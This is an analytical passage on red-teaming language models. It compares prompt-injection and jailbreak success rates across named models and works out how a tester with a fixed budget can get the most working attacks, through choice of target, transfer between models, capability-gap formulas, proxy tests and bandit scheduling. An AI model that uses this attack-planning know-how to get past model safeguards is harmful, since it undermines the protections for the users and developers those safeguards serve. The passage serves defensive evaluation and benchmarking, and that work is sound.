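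### Shared suites in system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's recent system cards include results from Gray Swan's injection benchmark and from the company's own tests. The shared benchmark lets readers compare Anthropic's models with other developers' models, while adaptive tests show what a determined attacker might achieve.

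Success rates per attempt and per scenario should be read differently. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card for Claude Fable 5, adaptive injections in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against that model and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the chance of success for each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who made all 200 would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. But the successes may be concentrated in a few scenarios, so a developer should also report how many scenarios the attacker broke.

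OpenAI and Google gave outsiders less to compare in the older cards that VentureBeat examined. Both companies had used outside testers, but outside testing doesn't replace a shared score, because readers can't tell whether two groups of testers tried equally hard.

Outside tests can find weaknesses that a card leaves out. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo raised its jailbreak success rate on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% by using multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's card had no comparable measurement. A suite of only single messages, such as MLCommons's, would also have missed this weakness, whichever models its attacks came from.

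## Which model to attack first on a limited budget

A test suite can only include attacks that people have already found, and some models take far more work to break than others. A tester with a fixed budget must therefore choose which model to spend it on. The best choice depends on what the tester wants the attacks for, and figures from the 2026 competition allow a rough calculation.

### Attempts per success

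If the attack success rate stays constant, the average number of attempts needed for one success is

1 / attack success rate.

Claude Opus 4.5, with an attack success rate of 0.5%, takes 200 attempts per success on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, takes about 12. Across all 13 models, participants needed about 31 attempts per success, not far from the 25 that *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives for the 2025 competition.

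The hardest targets seem to be taking more attempts to break. Contest participants in 2025 needed about 68 attempts per success on the hardest target. In the later bug bounty that Anthropic described, experts needed about 530 on the two hardest targets and seven on the weakest. The contests had different scenarios and attackers, but results from a shared benchmark suggest the same trend. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5.

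### An example with 10,000 attempts

Suppose a tester can afford 10,000 attempts and spends them all on one model. At the competition's rates, that gives about 50 successful attacks on Opus or 850 on Gemini. The number that should also work on another target is

attempts × success rate on the source × transfer rate.

Dziemian and colleagues found that 44–81% of the attacks that worked on Opus transferred to other models, so 50 such attacks should give 22 to 40 working attacks on any other target. The table below uses approximate transfer rates for attacks that worked on Gemini. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it uses the 1% measured for attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B, another easy target. For the other two models, it uses their average rates across the whole replayed collection (16% and 51%).

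| Target | Working attacks after starting with Opus | Working attacks after starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (strong) | 22–40 | about 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (middling) | 22–40 | about 136 |
| Nova 1 Premier (weak) | 22–40 | about 430 |

Opus is a better source of attacks than Gemini only when the target is Sonnet. Gemini yields 17 times as many attacks, so Opus is the better source only if its attacks transfer more than 17 times as well. This can happen only on targets where fewer than about 3–5% of Gemini's attacks work, which are probably only the most robust models. At the bug bounty's rates, attacks from the hardest targets would have to transfer about 75 times as well as those from the weakest.

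This holds even if every text that beats Opus also beats Gemini. Suppose the tester sends the same 10,000 texts to either model. The 850 that beat Gemini then include all 50 that beat Opus, so starting with Gemini yields at least as many attacks that work on any other target. Starting with Opus is better only if people write better attacks when they face a harder model, or if sorting through the extra 800 attacks costs too much. A program can run and judge most replays cheaply, so the budget case for starting with Opus depends mainly on whether people learn to write better attacks by working on hard targets.

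Gemini is also the better first target by number of scenarios broken. Participants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios after 12,000 attempts, so 10,000 attempts would probably break it in 13 at most. They broke Gemini in all 37, though with 19,600 attempts. Counting scenarios also shrinks the advantage of starting with Opus when the attacks are used on Sonnet, because the 22 to 40 working attacks from Opus could cover no more than about 13 scenarios, while the nine from Gemini could cover up to nine.

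### What the example assumes

The example assumes that success rates stay constant, which was roughly true over the whole competition. But successes on Gemini came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy, so a smaller budget might have produced a lower rate.

Success rates also vary greatly between scenarios. If participants had spread their attempts on Opus evenly, each scenario would have received about 324. At a uniform success rate of 0.5%, about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken by chance, but 24 did. With the same even spread, the 13 scenarios that participants broke would have taken about 70 attempts per success.

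A separate benchmark shows the same unevenness. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every try had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Attacks evidently succeed within a few tries in some cases but fail many times in others, so a tester who keeps attacking the same case will get less from each new try.

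The example also assumes that all 850 attacks on Gemini are different. The organisers removed exact copies for each model and scenario, but not lightly edited ones. If a tester kept at most nine attacks per scenario, as the organisers did for their suite, there would be no more than 333 attacks from Gemini. About three of those would work on Sonnet, 53 on Gemini 3 Pro and 170 on Nova. Opus would still be the better source of attacks only for Sonnet.

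Finally, the example assumes that attackers are equally skilled, although a few dozen people made most of the competition's attempts. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes an early experiment in which three leading models attacked one another, and the choice of attacker mattered about as much as the choice of defender. A team of beginners could spend its whole budget on Opus without finding a successful attack.

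### How the purpose changes the order

A tester looking for attacks that work on many models has the best reason to start with a hard target, but the second-hardest model may be a better source than the hardest. At a success rate of 1.0%, 10,000 attempts on Sonnet, the second-hardest model, would give about 100 attacks. Sonnet's attacks transferred 12–69% of the time, so between 12 and 69 of them should work on each other model, presumably with the fewest working on Opus, the hardest. On some targets, that is more than the 22 to 40 working attacks expected from starting with Opus.

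Someone checking a single weaker model before release should attack that model directly. With thinking on, Kimi K2 had an attack success rate of 4.8%, so 10,000 attempts would give about 480 successful attacks, many times more than the same number of attempts against Opus. Direct attacks can also reveal weaknesses that a stronger model doesn't have. Running an existing attack suite first still makes sense, because it costs little and may find failures immediately.

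Ranking models requires attempts on all of them, and the hard ones require the most. Splitting 10,000 attempts evenly across the competition's 13 models would give each about 770. The expected result would be four successes on Opus and eight on Sonnet, too small a difference to rank them reliably. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 0.5% and 1.0% at the usual 95% confidence level, a tester would need about 4,700 independent attempts on each model. About 700 each would be enough to distinguish Kimi K2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A sensible plan would therefore start with a small, equal number of attempts on every model and spend the rest on models whose results are close.

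The attacks that are useful for training defences are mostly those that still work on the model being trained. Attacks on Gemini would give Nova's developer many useful examples but would teach a model like Opus little. This is why the 2026 organisers included attacks on each partner company's own models in the set they shared with it.

Defences that only add text to a model's prompt may need even fewer source models. Helm and colleagues chose such defences for 82 models by measuring how similarly the models answered a set of questions. A defence developed on the most similar model worked 4.1% better than one developed on a model from the same provider, and defences developed on three models were enough to cover all 82. These results are about reusing defences, and attacks may not follow the same pattern.

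### Other places to start

A tester can begin with an easier model and move up. Early successes show which ideas are promising, whereas a team that starts with Opus may make hundreds of attempts before getting any feedback. Suppose the tester has 10,000 attempts and spends 2,000 on Gemini and the rest on Opus. If the success rates stay at 8.5% on Gemini and 0.5% on Opus, that gives 170 successful attacks on Gemini and 40 on Opus, ten fewer on Opus than if it got all 10,000 attempts. The practice on Gemini would make up for those ten if it raised the success rate on Opus to just over 0.6%.

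The main objection to starting with an easy model is that attacks that work on it may be useless on a hard one. None of the attacks replayed from Qwen beat Opus, although a person may still learn something from an easy model that helps on the next one. An experiment could settle this by giving two similar teams the same budget and letting only one practise on an easier model.

Testers can also attack several models at once by sending every text to all of them. This suits human red-teamers, whose time usually costs more than the extra queries. It also records which failed attacks on one model would have worked on another, information missing from the competition's transfer matrix. He and colleagues found, when they trained attack models, that using more than one target can also keep attackers from specialising too narrowly. However, people who see results from many models may start to favour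 attacks that beat the easy ones, and every closed model added gives another company a copy of the attacks.

When access to the target model is limited, a larger or stronger model may substitute for it at least as well as a similar one. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, jailbreaks chosen on the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 succeeded about 82% of the time on the 27-billion-parameter version. Jailbreaks chosen on Llama 3.3 70B, from a different developer, succeeded 88% of the time on the same target, though the two figures may not come from identical tests. A model chosen because it resembles one target may also be a poor choice for building a suite meant to test many.

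### Using capability to predict difficulty

Testers could save effort if they could predict which models will be hard to break. Panfilov and colleagues tried to predict this from the difference in capability between attacker and target. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would cooperate as attackers, then used four attack methods on 50 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 tries produced a harmful answer.

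They measured capability by the share of questions a model answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning, and defined the gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Their median curve across targets was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The strongest attack model in the study scored about 62%. By this formula, it would succeed on 68% of requests against a target scoring 40%, 31% against an equally capable target and 9% against one scoring 80%. A tester using an automated attacker should therefore either find a better attacker or start with a target that isn't far more capable than the one they have.

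Panfilov and colleagues also applied the curve to people, assuming a human score of 89.8%. The formula predicts that human testers would succeed on 49% of requests against a model scoring 85% but only 11% against one scoring 95%. This forecast is speculative because a test score is a poor measure of a red-teamer's skill and the four attack methods don't include everything people try. People can also take an idea that worked on one request and use it on the next.

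Later results give further reason for caution. In the 2026 competition, the correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and attackers' success was only −0.31, which is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that a weak model trained to attack might be an exception to the pattern. The 3-billion-parameter attack model trained by He and colleagues seems to be one, since it successfully attacked much larger commercial models.

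The capability gap between attacker and target is therefore more useful for choosing an automated attacker than for finding the hardest target. Even if an untrained attacker keeps failing against a very capable model, the model may not be well defended, and a better attacker might break it easily.

### Cheap substitutes for full attacks

A more direct way to estimate difficulty is to run a quick test on every model first. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) compared such tests with a full set of attacks on 33 small open models. Six attack methods produced 727 prompts per model for each of 300 harmful requests, for a total of more than seven million attempts. The full set took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end chip, while the quickest test, which sent the plain harmful request, took about one second.

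Plain requests rarely succeeded except on the weakest models, but ranking the models by plain requests gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the full attacks. Across six model families, the rank correlation was 0.94. Kendall's τ was 0.83, meaning the two tests put roughly nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. At the reported speeds, testing all 33 models takes under three hours with plain requests and about 4,800 hours with the full attacks.

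This is a good way to sort a large group of models, but it works worst for the most robust ones. Two very robust models may both refuse every plain request and look identical, even if one is much easier to break with a real attack. Beyer and colleagues, who tested only small models, found that plain requests gave the best ranking only with at least 50 prompts, and they expect more robust models to require more. A ranking based on plain requests can also be badly wrong, as it would have been for the fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 in the trigger experiments.

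In 2026, Helm and colleagues found that testers can also learn a lot about a model from a few prompts by comparing its answers with those of models they have already tested. With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, their method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, where guessing would give about 0.25. Even harmless prompts were useful for comparing models. The method works well for finding weak models that need urgent attention, but this result doesn't measure how accurately it finds the hardest target.

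### Adjusting the plan during a test

Testers don't have to fix the whole order in advance. Several recent studies treat red-teaming as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, where a player must learn which machine pays best while spending money on all of them. One solution, Thompson sampling, tracks each option's estimated success rate and how uncertain that estimate is. Before each choice, it randomly draws a plausible rate for every option and picks the option with the highest, so uncertain options still get some tries.

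*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) applies this approach to choosing among 30 attack methods, with at most five tries per harmful request. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, trying the methods in order of past success succeeded on 77% of requests, compared with 19% in random order. When the researchers added a filter called LlamaGuard, the success rate of the order based on past results fell to 19%, and the method that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten. Combining past results with a language model's advice and feedback from earlier requests raised the rate to 34.6%. A ranking of models could go out of date in the same way when a developer adds a filter, so testers should recheck it before committing most of their budget.

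Learning during the test can also reduce the number of attempts needed to break a hard target. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared random combinations of known requests and tactics with combinations chosen by a program that learned from each result. Over 10,000 attempts, learning raised the success rate from 25% to 57% on Mistral 7B, the easiest of three targets, and from 9% to 45% on Llama 3 70B, the hardest. Attempts per success on Llama fell from about 11 to two. The 10,000-attempt example, which assumes constant success rates, may therefore underestimate what a good learner could achieve on a hard model, although it is much easier to start learning from a 9% success rate than from 0.5%.

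These methods choose among attacks, so using them to choose a model requires a different reward. If every success earned the same reward, the program would soon send nearly all its attacks to the weakest model. To build a suite with broad coverage, the program could reward each new combination of model and scenario that an attack breaks. To find attacks that transfer widely, it could reward each new attack according to how many other models it also works on.

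The program also needs enough attempts to learn from. *Red-Bandit* (2025) reports an advantage for adaptive selection only when the budget allows enough exploration. *RedTWIZ* (2025) compared ways of dividing attempts among attack strategies. One strategy succeeded 81–83% of the time under three plans that each used it at least 27 times, but only four times out of seven under another. A good strategy can look mediocre after so few tries. The problem is much worse on a very hard target. A tester needs about 600 attempts on Opus 4.5 for a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with about 34 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.
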